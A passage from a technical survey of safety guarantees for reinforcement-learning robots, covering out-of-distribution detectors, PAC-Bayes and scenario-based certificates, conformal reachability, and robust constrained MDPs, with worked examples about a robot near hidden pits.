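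Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In a small grid world, a detector could list every arrangement that appeared in training and raise the alarm at any other. With enough training, the list would include every familiar arrangement. A sensor with a continuous scale can always produce a reading that is not on the list, so the detector has to guess which gaps between known readings are safe.

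The theorems rule out a single detector that works everywhere, but not detectors that work under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The theorems apply to independent inputs, and detection is unlikely to be easier for an agent whose steps depend on each other.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability from a weaker, non-uniform kind, in which the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker definition, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. This helps less with a safety guarantee, because testers who don't know which case applies may not know when they have enough training data.

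### Faults that develop over time

Some faults are hard to recognise from a single transition. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues give the example of dust on a camera lens, which causes a series of related errors instead of random misreadings. To imitate this, they added noise to an agent's observations throughout an episode. The noise was independent at each step until a random moment, after which it was correlated with the noise one or two steps earlier. Its overall level stayed the same.

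Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten observations and calculates statistics such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. This algorithm splits the data at random points and treats a case as odd if a few splits separate it from the rest. In the simplest test, with one-step correlation, DEXTER had an AUC of 0.89, while PEDM had 0.51, no better than guessing.

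DEXTER+C adds up how far the scores exceed their usual average and raises the alarm when the total passes a limit. In the same test it raised the alarm after about 20 steps, whereas PEDM with the same summing rule never did so in 200 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues set the limit from the highest total in each familiar episode, aiming for false alarms in 1% of episodes. As printed, however, their algorithm keeps the total from falling below zero in use but not in calibration. Totals can therefore be higher in use than in calibration, and the false-alarm rate can exceed 1%.

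DEXTER is worse at detecting sudden, severe faults. When a strong force acted on the cart with the pole, PEDM raised the alarm after 1.1 steps, while DEXTER+C did not raise it within 200. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Running both would catch more kinds of fault but could also produce more false alarms.

### Performance in 2026

The first OOD-RL-Bench results, from July 2026, cover eight detectors and nine kinds of fault in LunarLander. PEDM had the best average AUC, 0.874, but it took an average of 272 of the 334 steps left after the fault to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score from familiar validation data, and many abnormal scores stayed below that. Two faults were hard for every detector to catch. The best AUC was 0.70 when observations arrived late and 0.64 when one engine command had an altered effect.

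In a later, larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared fifteen detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. Their own detector, ACTI, predicts the next state from the current one and the current state from the next. It compares the result with what is normal at that point in an episode and averages over 20 steps. The backward prediction brought no measurable benefit, so they recommend a simpler version without it.

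The table shows averages for the four faults that could be tested in every task: noisy sensors, lost sensor readings, a sudden shift in readings and a stuck actuator.

| Detector | AUC | False alarms when it catches 95% of abnormal steps | Average steps from fault to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 13 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 28.5% | 132 |
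| State autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% | 31 |

The delays in the last column are for a different threshold, which raises an alarm on about 5% of familiar steps. The study did not include Prashant and colleagues' detector, but the state autoencoder is a related, simpler one.

A false-alarm rate of 12.8% is a problem when unfamiliar situations are rare. If 1% of a robot's steps are unfamiliar, 10,000 steps contain 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,900 familiar ones. A detector with ACTI's average rates would raise 95 correct alarms and about 1,270 false ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. People who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms altogether.

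The 95% in the table isn't guaranteed to hold for new faults, because the researchers found the threshold by looking at the scores of abnormal steps, which a designer can't do for a fault nobody has listed. None of the faults involves a new object, so the results also don't show how often these detectors would recognise cardboard over a pit.

None of the fifteen detectors uses rewards, so rare rewards don't affect the scores directly, and no detector would raise the alarm if management changed the delivery door. Rare rewards can still affect the scores indirectly. If an agent finds one rewarded route and keeps repeating it, the detector's training data comes from a single corridor, so it may treat every harmless detour as unfamiliar.

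### From an alarm to safety

An OOD detector has no definition of harm, so it may flag a new carpet but miss a danger that was common in training. If the robot often fell while learning the short route beside the pit, a fall there is a familiar transition, and the detector may not flag it.

Prashant and colleagues ended the episode at each alarm and recorded whether the alarm was correct. Ending a simulation is harmless, but a real system needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues mention a self-driving car that responds by parking at the side of the road. A wheeled robot can often stop and ask a human mentor, but a spacecraft that cuts its engines during landing will crash.

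The detector also has to respond in time. If the robot moves one metre per step, it travels 11 metres during an 11-step delay before the alarm. Detectors that judge transitions can only respond after the transition has happened. If the robot's state consists only of its position and heading, it does not include the cardboard, and the first unusual transition is the fall. A camera could show the cardboard earlier, but this helps only if the detector uses the image and recognises it as unfamiliar.

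The tester in the building with pits had to allow 1% for kinds of episodes that the tests never sampled. If a detector caught 95% of these episodes in time and the response always worked, the allowance would fall to 0.05%. But the 95% rate would have to hold for situations that nobody listed, such as cardboard over a pit. Without evidence or a justified assumption about those situations, the tester has to keep the full 1%.

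## Policies certified on a sample of environments

A tester can treat a whole environment as a random draw, whereas a detector has to judge each situation as it arises. For example, after a robot trains in some buildings, the tester can calculate how often it can be expected to fail in a new building from the same source. The tester doesn't have to list what the new building contains, but the result depends on the building coming from that source.

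### A bound for the next room

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to a four-legged robot that crosses furnished rooms using a camera. In the "Sim" stage, the robot practised in simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture. In the "Lab" stage, it adjusted its behaviour in up to 1,000 simulated rooms with realistic layouts and furniture, drawn independently from one source. The guarantee covers new rooms from that source.

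The robot has two policies. The task policy earns reward for getting closer to a target, while the backup policy learns to keep away from obstacles. At every step, the backup policy receives the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it can learn from near misses. Its training also produces an estimate of how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes a given action and then moves as safely as it can. If the task policy proposes an action that would bring the robot too close, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

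The safety margin needs tuning. In the realistic rooms, the robot succeeded in 67.8% of episodes with a margin of 0.05, in 78.6% with 0.10 and in 76.2% with 0.15. A large margin can steer the robot away from its target, or even into a tight corner.

The guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. At the start of each episode, the task policy receives a random list of numbers that influences which route it takes. The Sim stage uses a fixed distribution for these numbers, called the prior (P₀). The Lab stage leaves the neural networks alone and changes only this distribution, and the result is the posterior (P). With confidence 1 − δ over the choice of N Lab rooms,

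R_D(P) ≥ R_M(P) − √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

- R_D(P) is the expected score in a new room. For the success bound, an episode scores 1 if the robot reaches the target without a collision and 0 otherwise.
- R_M(P) is the average score in the N Lab rooms.
- KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the Lab stage has moved the distribution. It is zero if nothing has changed.
- ln(2√N/δ) is the cost of confidence, which rises as δ gets smaller.
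- Dividing by 2N shrinks the deduction as the number of rooms grows.

With 1,000 rooms and 99% confidence, the deduction is 6.6 percentage points if the distribution hasn't changed, and 9.7 points if the divergence is 10. With 100 rooms and no change, it is 19.5 points. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version of the formula for their published results.

The formula includes the divergence because the Lab stage favours behaviour that did well in those particular rooms, partly by luck. The zero-failure calculation avoids this problem by testing a finished policy in fresh rooms. A PAC-Bayes bound allows the same rooms to be used for both training and certification, but requires a larger deduction.

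| Result in realistic rooms | With backup policy | Without backup policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success, certified | 70.1% | 29.7% |
| Success, measured in new simulated rooms | 78.6% | 36.6% |
| Success, 30 trials with the real robot | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| No collision, certified | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| No collision, measured in new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% |
| No collision, 30 trials with the real robot | 86.7% | 43.3% |

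The backup policy more than doubled the certified rates, but a certificate of 70.8% still allows collisions in up to 29.2% of episodes. If some rooms were 3.5 times as common in use as in the Lab stage, that limit would rise above 100% and the certificate would guarantee nothing. Adding rooms can tighten a certificate without improving the robot's performance. In a simpler task with bare rooms, increasing the number of rooms from 100 to 2,000 raised certified success from 77.8% to 90.0%, while measured success stayed at about 95%.

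The real-robot results are encouraging but don't confirm the guarantee. Hsu and colleagues ran three trials in each of ten real locations. They chose locations that resembled the Lab rooms, so these were not a random sample of real rooms. They acknowledge that the guarantee assumes no shift between Lab and real environments, so strictly it covers only the simulated rooms.

The bound remains valid when rewards are rare, but if the robot never finds the target, R_M(P) is zero and the success certificate gives no useful guarantee. A robot that never moves could still have an excellent collision certificate. That certificate also covers only the obstacles the designers included in the distance signal, which may leave out hazards such as pits.

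### Carrying a bound over to a changed policy

The owner of a certified robot may want to retrain it if it is too slow. The old certificate doesn't apply to the new policy, and testing the new policy risks accidents. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) calculates a bound for the new policy before its first run.

They first test the original policy using the scenario approach, a theory for making a decision that satisfies all N random samples and then bounding the chance that the next sample violates it. Suppose the decision has d adjustable numbers, and the constraints are convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. The bound ε then solves

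Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N, and β is the permitted chance of error. With d = 1, this becomes (1 − ε)^N = β, which is the zero-failure calculation. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, one adjustable number gives a bound of 0.3% and five give about 0.9%, because each extra number makes it easier to fit the sample by luck.

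The main theorem of Cloete and colleagues concerns episodes of at most T steps. Suppose the tested policy violates the safety requirement with probability at most ε_base. If the changed policy is never more than α times as likely as the tested one to choose any action in any state, and the environment stays the same, then

ε_task = ε_base × α^T

is an upper bound on the changed policy's probability of a violation. The probability of an episode is a product that includes one action probability for each step. If each of these grows by a factor of at most α, no episode can become more than α^T times as likely. Adding up all the episodes that end in a violation gives the theorem.

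This factor limits the density ratio for whole episodes, and it grows very quickly:

| Allowed ratio per step | Factor after 21 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 145 |
| 1.05 | 2.8 | 131 | 39 billion |

If a tested policy has a bound of 0.3%, a ratio of 1.01 per step raises the bound to 0.8% over 100 steps, and a ratio of 1.05 raises it to 39%.

The growth is most damaging in sparse-reward tasks, which tend to have long episodes. A deeper problem is that the same argument limits how much more likely success can become. Suppose the tested robot reaches the door in one episode out of 1,000, and its owner wants a policy that reaches it half the time. Then α^T must be at least 500, which raises a 0.3% bound on falls to a meaningless 150%. The method can improve a policy that already finds the reward, but it can't certify a change from almost never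 finding it to finding it regularly.

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a hazard. Cloete and colleagues trained the original policy with a sparse reward until it usually succeeded, then ran about 10,000 episodes, which gave a bound of 0.9% on the chance of entering the hazard or running out of time, with a permitted error of one in ten million. To keep T small, they had the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual. They also cut the maximum episode length from 100 steps to 21, because the trained robot needed only about 14 on average.

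They then changed the policy to make the robot faster. At each step, their program replaced the new policy's action probabilities with the closest ones within the allowed ratio. At α = 1.12, the bound rose to 10%, while the average successful episode shortened by only 2%, from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At about α = 1.25, the bound reached 100%.

Testing the changed policies directly gave much better bounds, around 2.5% over the same range of α with 1,000 test episodes per setting. One version, trained with the ratio limit, kept that bound even at α = 100 and finished in about 12 steps. Direct testing is therefore the better choice when the new policy can be run safely, and the theorem is more useful when even the first run is dangerous.

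The theorem also covers changes in the environment, with the limit α applied to the product of the action and transition probabilities. The bound can then be extremely pessimistic. If waxing a floor raises the chance of a skid from 1% to 2% per step, then α = 2, and the factor over 21 steps is about 2 million. The average number of skids per trip rises only from 0.2 to 0.4, but the bound has to allow for a skid at every step. No finite α exists for cardboard that gives way, because the tested floor never did.

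### Checking the path with a learned model

Another way to avoid the factor α^T is to calculate where the robot could end up. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict the robot's next state, and then allow for the network's errors:

1. The policy runs for 1,000 episodes in the environment. The network predicts each path from its starting state, and conformal prediction converts the errors into a margin for each step. A new path should stay within all its margins with 90% probability.
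2. The network predicts paths from 2,000 new starting states. Verification software checks whether any state within the margins is unsafe, which is called reachability analysis.
3. The tester takes the share of paths that pass this check, subtracts 3 percentage points for sampling error, and multiplies the result by 0.90 and 0.95. The last factor reflects the 5% chance of an unlucky sample of starting states.

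Even if all 2,000 paths pass, the formula gives only 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 83%. More test paths would raise this limit only slightly. A much higher certificate would require smaller permitted errors and therefore wider margins, which are more likely to touch an unsafe state.

The proof also assumes that the 90% holds separately for every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over random starting states, so the margins may be too narrow for a difficult corner of the building. A tester could rely on the average guarantee alone by subtracting 10 percentage points for this error instead of multiplying by 0.90. The two bounds are almost the same when nearly all paths pass.

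Ma and colleagues compared their method with five other safe-learning algorithms in seven simulated settings. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, none of the other algorithms had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second), while the new method still certified a high probability of safety at 50 steps (2.5 seconds). In the drone tasks, two of the other algorithms also had long-lasting guarantees, but only because their drones stayed almost still, which earned hardly any reward.

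Short horizons are a serious limitation when rewards are rare. If the robot needs 200 steps to reach the door, a 50-step certificate covers only the first quarter of the trip. The experiments don't test this, since the cart earned a reward for every step the pole stayed upright and the drones earned rewards for approaching the goal. Ma and colleagues also assume that the robot observes its complete state, which they call the most important open problem.

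### Practising where the certificate is weak

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use the uncertain parts of a certificate to decide what an agent should practise next. Their algorithm draws two boundaries in an autoencoder's compressed version of the agent's observations, one around a cautious estimate of the safe states and the other around a more generous one.

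States between the boundaries are "tentatively unsafe", often because the agent has rarely visited them. The algorithm generates more states like these, looks for starting states that led to similar ones, and trains the agent from those starting states. It then calculates new lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safety violation, using a version of the scenario approach that permits some violations in the sample.

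Each method in the table trained for 100,000 more episodes after the same initial training. The certificates use 1,000 sampled episodes and a permitted error of 0.1%.

| Bounds on the probability of a violation | Cart and pole | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 21–48% | 11–41% |
| After more ordinary training | 21–43% | 20–45% |
| After the new method | 10–15% | 9–18% |
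| After curriculum adversarial training, the closest rival | 10–19% | 9–24% |

Targeted practice clearly helped, while more ordinary training hardly narrowed the range. The upper figure matters most for safety, and 15% or 18% would still be far too high for most physical robots.

The certificate requires every permitted starting state to be safe and the sampled trajectories to be representative of those in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call the second condition "a trivial assumption", but it is the hardest to meet in an open world. Even if no new objects appear, their method makes the condition easy to violate because its extra training favours difficult starting states. The final certificate therefore needs fresh episodes with starting states in their normal proportions.

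The generated states can fill gaps between situations the agent has encountered. But the autoencoder learned from those same situations, so there is little reason to expect it to generate a hazard absent from them, such as a pit covered with cardboard.

### What "the same source" could mean in an open world

All four methods need either independent samples of the environments where the policy will be used, or a known limit on how far those environments differ from the sampled ones. The theorem in *SPoRt* includes such a limit, but someone still has to establish it. The meaning of these guarantees therefore depends heavily on how the tester defines the source of the samples.

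The environments may come from a computer program or a collection of room models. This makes it easy to sample them and satisfy the assumptions, but the guarantee covers only environments that source can produce.

The source may instead be a population of real buildings, such as all the hospitals that have ordered the robot. Random sampling from the buildings where the robot will be used can cover hazards that nobody has imagined. If a tester picks 1,000 buildings at random from a very large population, and one in 100 has cardboard over a pit, the sample will contain about ten with the hazard, and any falls there will count towards the measured failure rate. If only one building in 100,000 has it, the sample will probably contain none, but such buildings can add at most 0.001 percentage points to the average failure rate.

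This requires a lot of testing because the tester has to sample buildings, not just trips. A thousand clean trips in ten buildings provide only ten independent samples of buildings. If the robot was safe in all ten, up to 26% of buildings could still be dangerous, according to the zero-failure calculation at 95% confidence. An average over buildings can also hide one in which the robot falls on every trip.

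A random sample also gives some information about objects it doesn't contain. Suppose a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen buildings finds ten kinds of hazard that each appear in only one building. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next building contains a new kind of hazard at about ten in 1,000, or 1%. A designer can use this estimate to set the allowance for unsampled situations, which would otherwise be a guess.

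The estimate is still valid only if the next building comes from the same population as the sample, and real populations change. A supplier may introduce a new type of floor cover, or workers may start laying cardboard across gaps to help the robot cross. A sample taken before such a change can't show how common the new hazard will be, so testers would have to keep sampling while the robot is in use and withdraw the certificate when the buildings no longer match the original sample.

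## Training against the worst case in a set of environments

A designer who can't sample the buildings where a robot will work can instead state how far those buildings might differ from the training environment, then train the robot for the worst case within that limit. The guarantee holds for every building within the limit the designer chooses, but not for any outside it. The designer doesn't need to know how common each type of building is.

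### Planning against an adversary

The limit takes the form of an uncertainty set, a collection of transition probabilities that the designer considers possible. A robust MDP is a Markov decision process in which an imaginary adversary picks the transition probabilities from this set to make the agent's return as low as possible. The robust Bellman equation, which Iyengar published in 2005, finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step of an episode:

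V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V_{h+1}(s′) ]

- V_h(s) is the return the agent can secure from state s at step h, whatever the adversary does.
- r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a.
- U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for that state and action.
- The sum is the average value of the next state s′ under the probabilities P.

Suppose an action takes the robot to the door with probability 0.9 and into a pit with probability 0.1. The door is worth 1 and the pit 0, so the action is worth 0.9 in training. The designer measures shifts by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the designer allows a total variation of 0.05, the adversary moves 0.05 of the probability from the door to the pit, and the action's worst-case value is 0.85. Suppose a second action reaches the door with probability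 0.87 in training and its allowed shift is only 0.01. Its worst-case value is 0.86, so the robust policy chooses it.

Designers can use the same equation to limit harm. If a fall counts as 1 and the adversary maximises instead of minimising, the result is an upper bound on the probability of a fall in every environment in the set. For the first action, the bound is 15% instead of 10%. Designers can also use this calculation to decide which actions a shield should block.

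### Separate choices for each state and action

The equation works because the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, a condition called (s, a)-rectangularity. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that without any such condition, finding the best policy is NP-hard even for convex uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

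Rectangularity makes the guarantee more pessimistic. Suppose rubber flooring is slippery only in hot weather and concrete only in cold weather. A route crosses one stretch of each, and a slippery stretch causes a fall 5% of the time. In any real weather, the chance of a fall is at most 5%. A rectangular set also includes the case where both stretches are slippery on the same trip, even though this can't happen, which raises the worst-case chance to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The bound is still valid because the set contains all the real cases, but it may lead the designer to reject a good route.

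Researchers have tried to reduce this pessimism. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes sets that link the transitions in different states, and s-rectangular sets, where the adversary chooses for all the actions in a state together. Against this adversary, the best policy may have to pick actions at random, so that no single choice by the adversary is bad for all of them. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) treats rectangularity and whether the uncertainty is static as separate properties. A static adversary has to make the same choice each time the agent returns to a state, which suits a permanently worn floor better than one that workers wax from time to time.

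### How small shifts add up

A set that allows only small changes to the environment at each step can still allow a large change over a whole episode. If a robot never falls into a pit in training, but an adversary can give it a 0.01 probability of falling at each step, its chance of falling within 100 steps rises from zero to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) derive a related formula in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. If each of H steps earns up to 1 point and the allowed shift is ρ, the robust values of the best and worst states differ by at most (1 − (1 − ρ)^H)/ρ. With ρ = 0.01 and H = 100, this limit is about 63 points instead of 100, because the adversary has probably acted before the later rewards arrive.

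| Allowed shift per step | Added chance of a fall after 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.001 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 63% | 99% |

These figures add to the fall rate measured in training. If a robot's bound is 0.3% over 100 steps, allowing a shift of 0.0001 per step raises it to about 1.3%. Unlike the factor α^T in *SPoRt*, this sum remains finite for a fall that never happened in training. But the designer needs evidence that the shift is that small. By the rule of three, ruling out a one-in-10,000 chance of an unexpected fall for one action in one state takes about 30,000 trials without such a fall, in the building where the robot will be used.

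Worst-case training also works poorly when episodes are long and rewards are rare. If the door is 200 steps away and the adversary can shift 0.05 of the transition probability to a pit at each step, no policy can guarantee reaching the door with a probability above 0.95^200, or about 0.004%. Every policy, including standing still, then scores close to zero, so the scores barely distinguish a good route from a useless one. If success depends on a single transition with a training probability of 0.05 or less, the adversary can reduce that probability to zero.

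### Measures of distance and unseen outcomes

The choice of distance measure decides whether the set includes outcomes that never occurred in training. Two common measures compare the new probability P of each outcome with its training probability P₀ by division:

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ P ln(P/P₀).
- The chi-square divergence is Σ (P − P₀)²/P₀.

Giving any probability to outcomes that had probability zero in training makes both measures infinite, so a set with a finite radius excludes these outcomes. Total variation subtracts probabilities instead of dividing them, so a set defined by it can include such outcomes.

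The table compares sets for an action that leads either to the door or into a pit. Radii of 0.05 for total variation, 0.0122 for Kullback–Leibler and 0.0278 for chi-square all give the same worst case when the training risk is 10%.

| Chance of the pit in training | Worst case, total variation | Worst case, Kullback–Leibler | Worst case, chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
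| 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. With a radius of 5 centimetres, the adversary could move 5% of the probability to a pit one metre away, but only 0.5% to a pit ten metres away. This suits a robot that may skid a little further than expected. As with total variation, the set can include outcomes that had zero probability in training.

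Designers should check how a proof defines "total variation", because some definitions exclude unseen outcomes. Lu and colleagues point out that much earlier theory used such a definition. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it too. Lu and colleagues use a broader definition that includes unseen outcomes, and show that the usual method of calculating the worst case still works.

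Even the broader definition covers only outcomes that are already states in the model. If "in the pit" is a state, the adversary can send the robot there from any square, so the model doesn't have to include cardboard. But a robot that drives onto cardboard over a pit is almost certain to fall, which is a far larger change in probability than 5%. Covering this case would require a radius close to 1 at that square. A designer who doesn't know which square it is would need the same radius everywhere, and then no moving robot would have a useful guarantee. These sets are therefore better suited to slight changes across many squares than to a complete change at one.

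### Why interaction may not reveal the danger

The calculation so far requires the designer to know the training probabilities. A learning agent has to estimate them, and it can do so only for transitions from states it visits. Lu and colleagues prove that this limit can make robust learning impossible, even in a world with two states.

In their example, the agent starts in a good state that earns 1 point per step. In training it always stays there. There is also a bad state that earns nothing, where one of two actions gives a better chance of returning to the good state. The example has two versions, which differ only in which action is better. Since the agent never visits the bad state in training, it collects the same data in both versions.

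In deployment, the adversary can move the agent to the bad state with probability ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.05, and the two actions return the agent to the good state with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the training dynamics. Over the three steps of the example, choosing the wrong action reduces the average reward by 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.04 points per episode. More training episodes would not help the agent choose the right action. Its total regret, the reward it loses compared with the best robust policy, therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

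Lu and colleagues call this problem the curse of support shift. A simulator that can start the agent in any state removes it, as does a stored dataset that covers the bad state well. The problem remains in practice if the agent can reach the bad state during training but almost never does. At a probability of 2^−30 per episode, one visit would take about a billion episodes on average.

He and colleagues use a visitation ratio, a density-ratio bound on visits to states, to measure how serious the problem is. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state under the worst-case dynamics by the probability in training, and take the highest result. In their upper bounds, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to this ratio, and their lower bounds show that this dependence is unavoidable. If the worst case makes one corner of the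 building 1,000 times as common as in training, the agent may need 1,000 times as many episodes.

Their algorithm also did well in Frozen Lake, a grid world where the agent has to cross ice without falling into holes. It earned a higher average reward than its non-robust counterpart in most of the altered environments, but the comparison did not count falls.

### What a dead end restores

Robust learning becomes possible again if there is at least one state where even the best policy has a worst-case expected return of zero, an assumption Lu and colleagues call vanishing minimal value. The adversary does the most damage by moving probability to such a state. Once there, the agent can't lose more reward by choosing badly, so it doesn't need to have practised in that state.

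They prove that the worst case over a total-variation set then equals (1 − ρ) times the worst case over a set with a density-ratio bound of 1/(1 − ρ). In the door-and-pit example, ρ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 1.053, so the probability of the pit can rise from 10% to about 10.53%, which leaves about 89.47% for the door. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.85, as before. The ratio set contains only outcomes that can occur in training, so the agent can learn about all of them by interaction.

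Their learning algorithm counts the transitions it has seen, plans against the adversary with a bonus for poorly explored actions, and runs the resulting policy to collect more data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs grows as min(H, 1/ρ) × H² × S × A / ε², where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted loss of reward. For 100-step episodes, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts this number by a factor of ten. A stronger adversary makes the problem easier to learn because distant rewards matter less, but it also lowers the best guaranteed return.

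The building with pits satisfies the assumption because a robot in a pit earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Lu and colleagues also apply their result to inventory control, where an excessive backlog of orders leads to an emergency state with no further reward. They write that the assumption naturally fits sparse rewards, but a sparse reward alone doesn't guarantee that it holds. If the building had no pits and the robot had some chance of reaching the door from every state, even the worst state would have a positive value. The designer could then add an imaginary pit to the model, which would still give a valid lower bound on the return, but a more pessimistic one.

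This result requires a total-variation set. With such a set and a dead end, the worst case makes no state other than the dead end more likely than it was in training, as He and colleagues explain. This isn't true for Kullback–Leibler or chi-square sets. If training never leads straight into a pit from some square, an adversary with one of these sets can't send the robot from that square into the pit, but it may make a rare and dangerous ledge much more common, so the robot needs experience of the ledge.

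### Why robust reward is not safety

The worst-case assumption protects reward, which can differ from safety. In the earlier comparison, the 30-step route beside the pit had a value of 0.70 and the safe 50-step route 0.61. If an adversary can shift 0.01 of the transition probability into a pit at every step, these values drop to about 0.52 and 0.37. Worst-case training therefore strengthens the preference for the dangerous route, because the longer route gives the adversary more chances to act.

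The robot may also reach a state where it can no longer earn reward but can still cause harm. Suppose it skids onto a ledge and can't get back to the door. If it stays still, nobody gets hurt, but if it drives on, it lands on someone below. Both actions earn zero reward, so neither adds to its regret. A robot that never visited the ledge in training has no basis for choosing the harmless action, even though the learning theorem holds.

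A designer could instead give a reward of 1 for each episode without a fall. A fallen robot would then score zero whatever it did afterward, so the assumption would hold for this reward too. But a robot could earn a perfect score by standing still, so the designer needs a reward for useful work and a separate limit on harm.

### Adding a limit on harm

In a robust constrained MDP, the agent seeks the highest worst-case reward among policies whose worst-case cost stays within a budget. The designer supplies the cost function, the budget and the set of possible environments, called the uncertainty set. Reward and cost each have their own worst case, since the environment with the highest cost may not be the one with the lowest reward.

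Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, put this into practice with neural networks. Their uncertainty sets use optimal transport cost, a general measure that includes total variation and Wasserstein distance as special cases. Training has three main parts:

1. The agent collects ordinary data in one unaltered training environment.
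2. One network changes the recorded next states to lower the predicted future reward, and another changes them to raise the predicted future cost.
3. The agent updates its estimates and its policy with these altered records, but never experiences the alterations.

They prove that, under technical conditions, changing the next states in this way gives the true worst case over the set. The proof assumes optimal changes, which trained networks can only approximate, so it does not certify the finished policy.

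Queeney and colleagues ran experiments on five simulated tasks with a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and the safety budget allowed 100 of them to violate the safety rule. The researchers trained five policies for each task with each method, then tested them in environments with altered physical properties. The table gives reward and cost relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

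| Training method | Test cases within budget | Reward | Cost | Extra requirement during data collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | None |
| Adversary controls 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | Real interference |
| Adversary controls 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | Real interference |
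| Varied simulators, correct property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | Adjustable simulator |
| Varied simulators, wrong property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | Adjustable simulator |
| Risk-averse model uncertainty | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | None |

The new method greatly improved safety without interfering with the agent during training, but it still exceeded the budget in 13% of cases. The methods that did interfere were similarly safe in testing, but the stronger one led to the highest training costs in the four-legged tasks. Varying the simulator helped much less when the designers varied a property other than the one that changed in the test. Agents could earn up to 1 point at every step, so the experiments provide little evidence about sparse rewards.

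The uncertainty set in this version of the method also leaves out the fall through cardboard, although the general theory can cover a sudden fall. The set changes each part of the robot's movement by an average of 2%. When a robot drives over a level floor, its height doesn't change, and 2% of zero is zero, so the set doesn't include a drop.

Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to choose the distance measure and radius, and that a large set can make the agent too cautious. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides the uncertainty set into several levels of increasing radius to make the calculation manageable, but the designer still has to choose the largest radius.

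### Guarantees for reward and harm together

Many algorithms for ordinary constrained tasks turn the budget into a penalty and raise its weight while the agent exceeds the budget. In those tasks, under mild conditions, the best penalised value equals the value of the best policy within the budget. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove with a two-state example that this equality can fail once there is an adversary, because the worst-case environment changes with the policy. Their algorithm uses no penalty weights and remained safe in a grid world, whereas a non-robust method could exceed the budget in the worst case. They note that the gap between the two values doesn't prove that every penalty method will fail.

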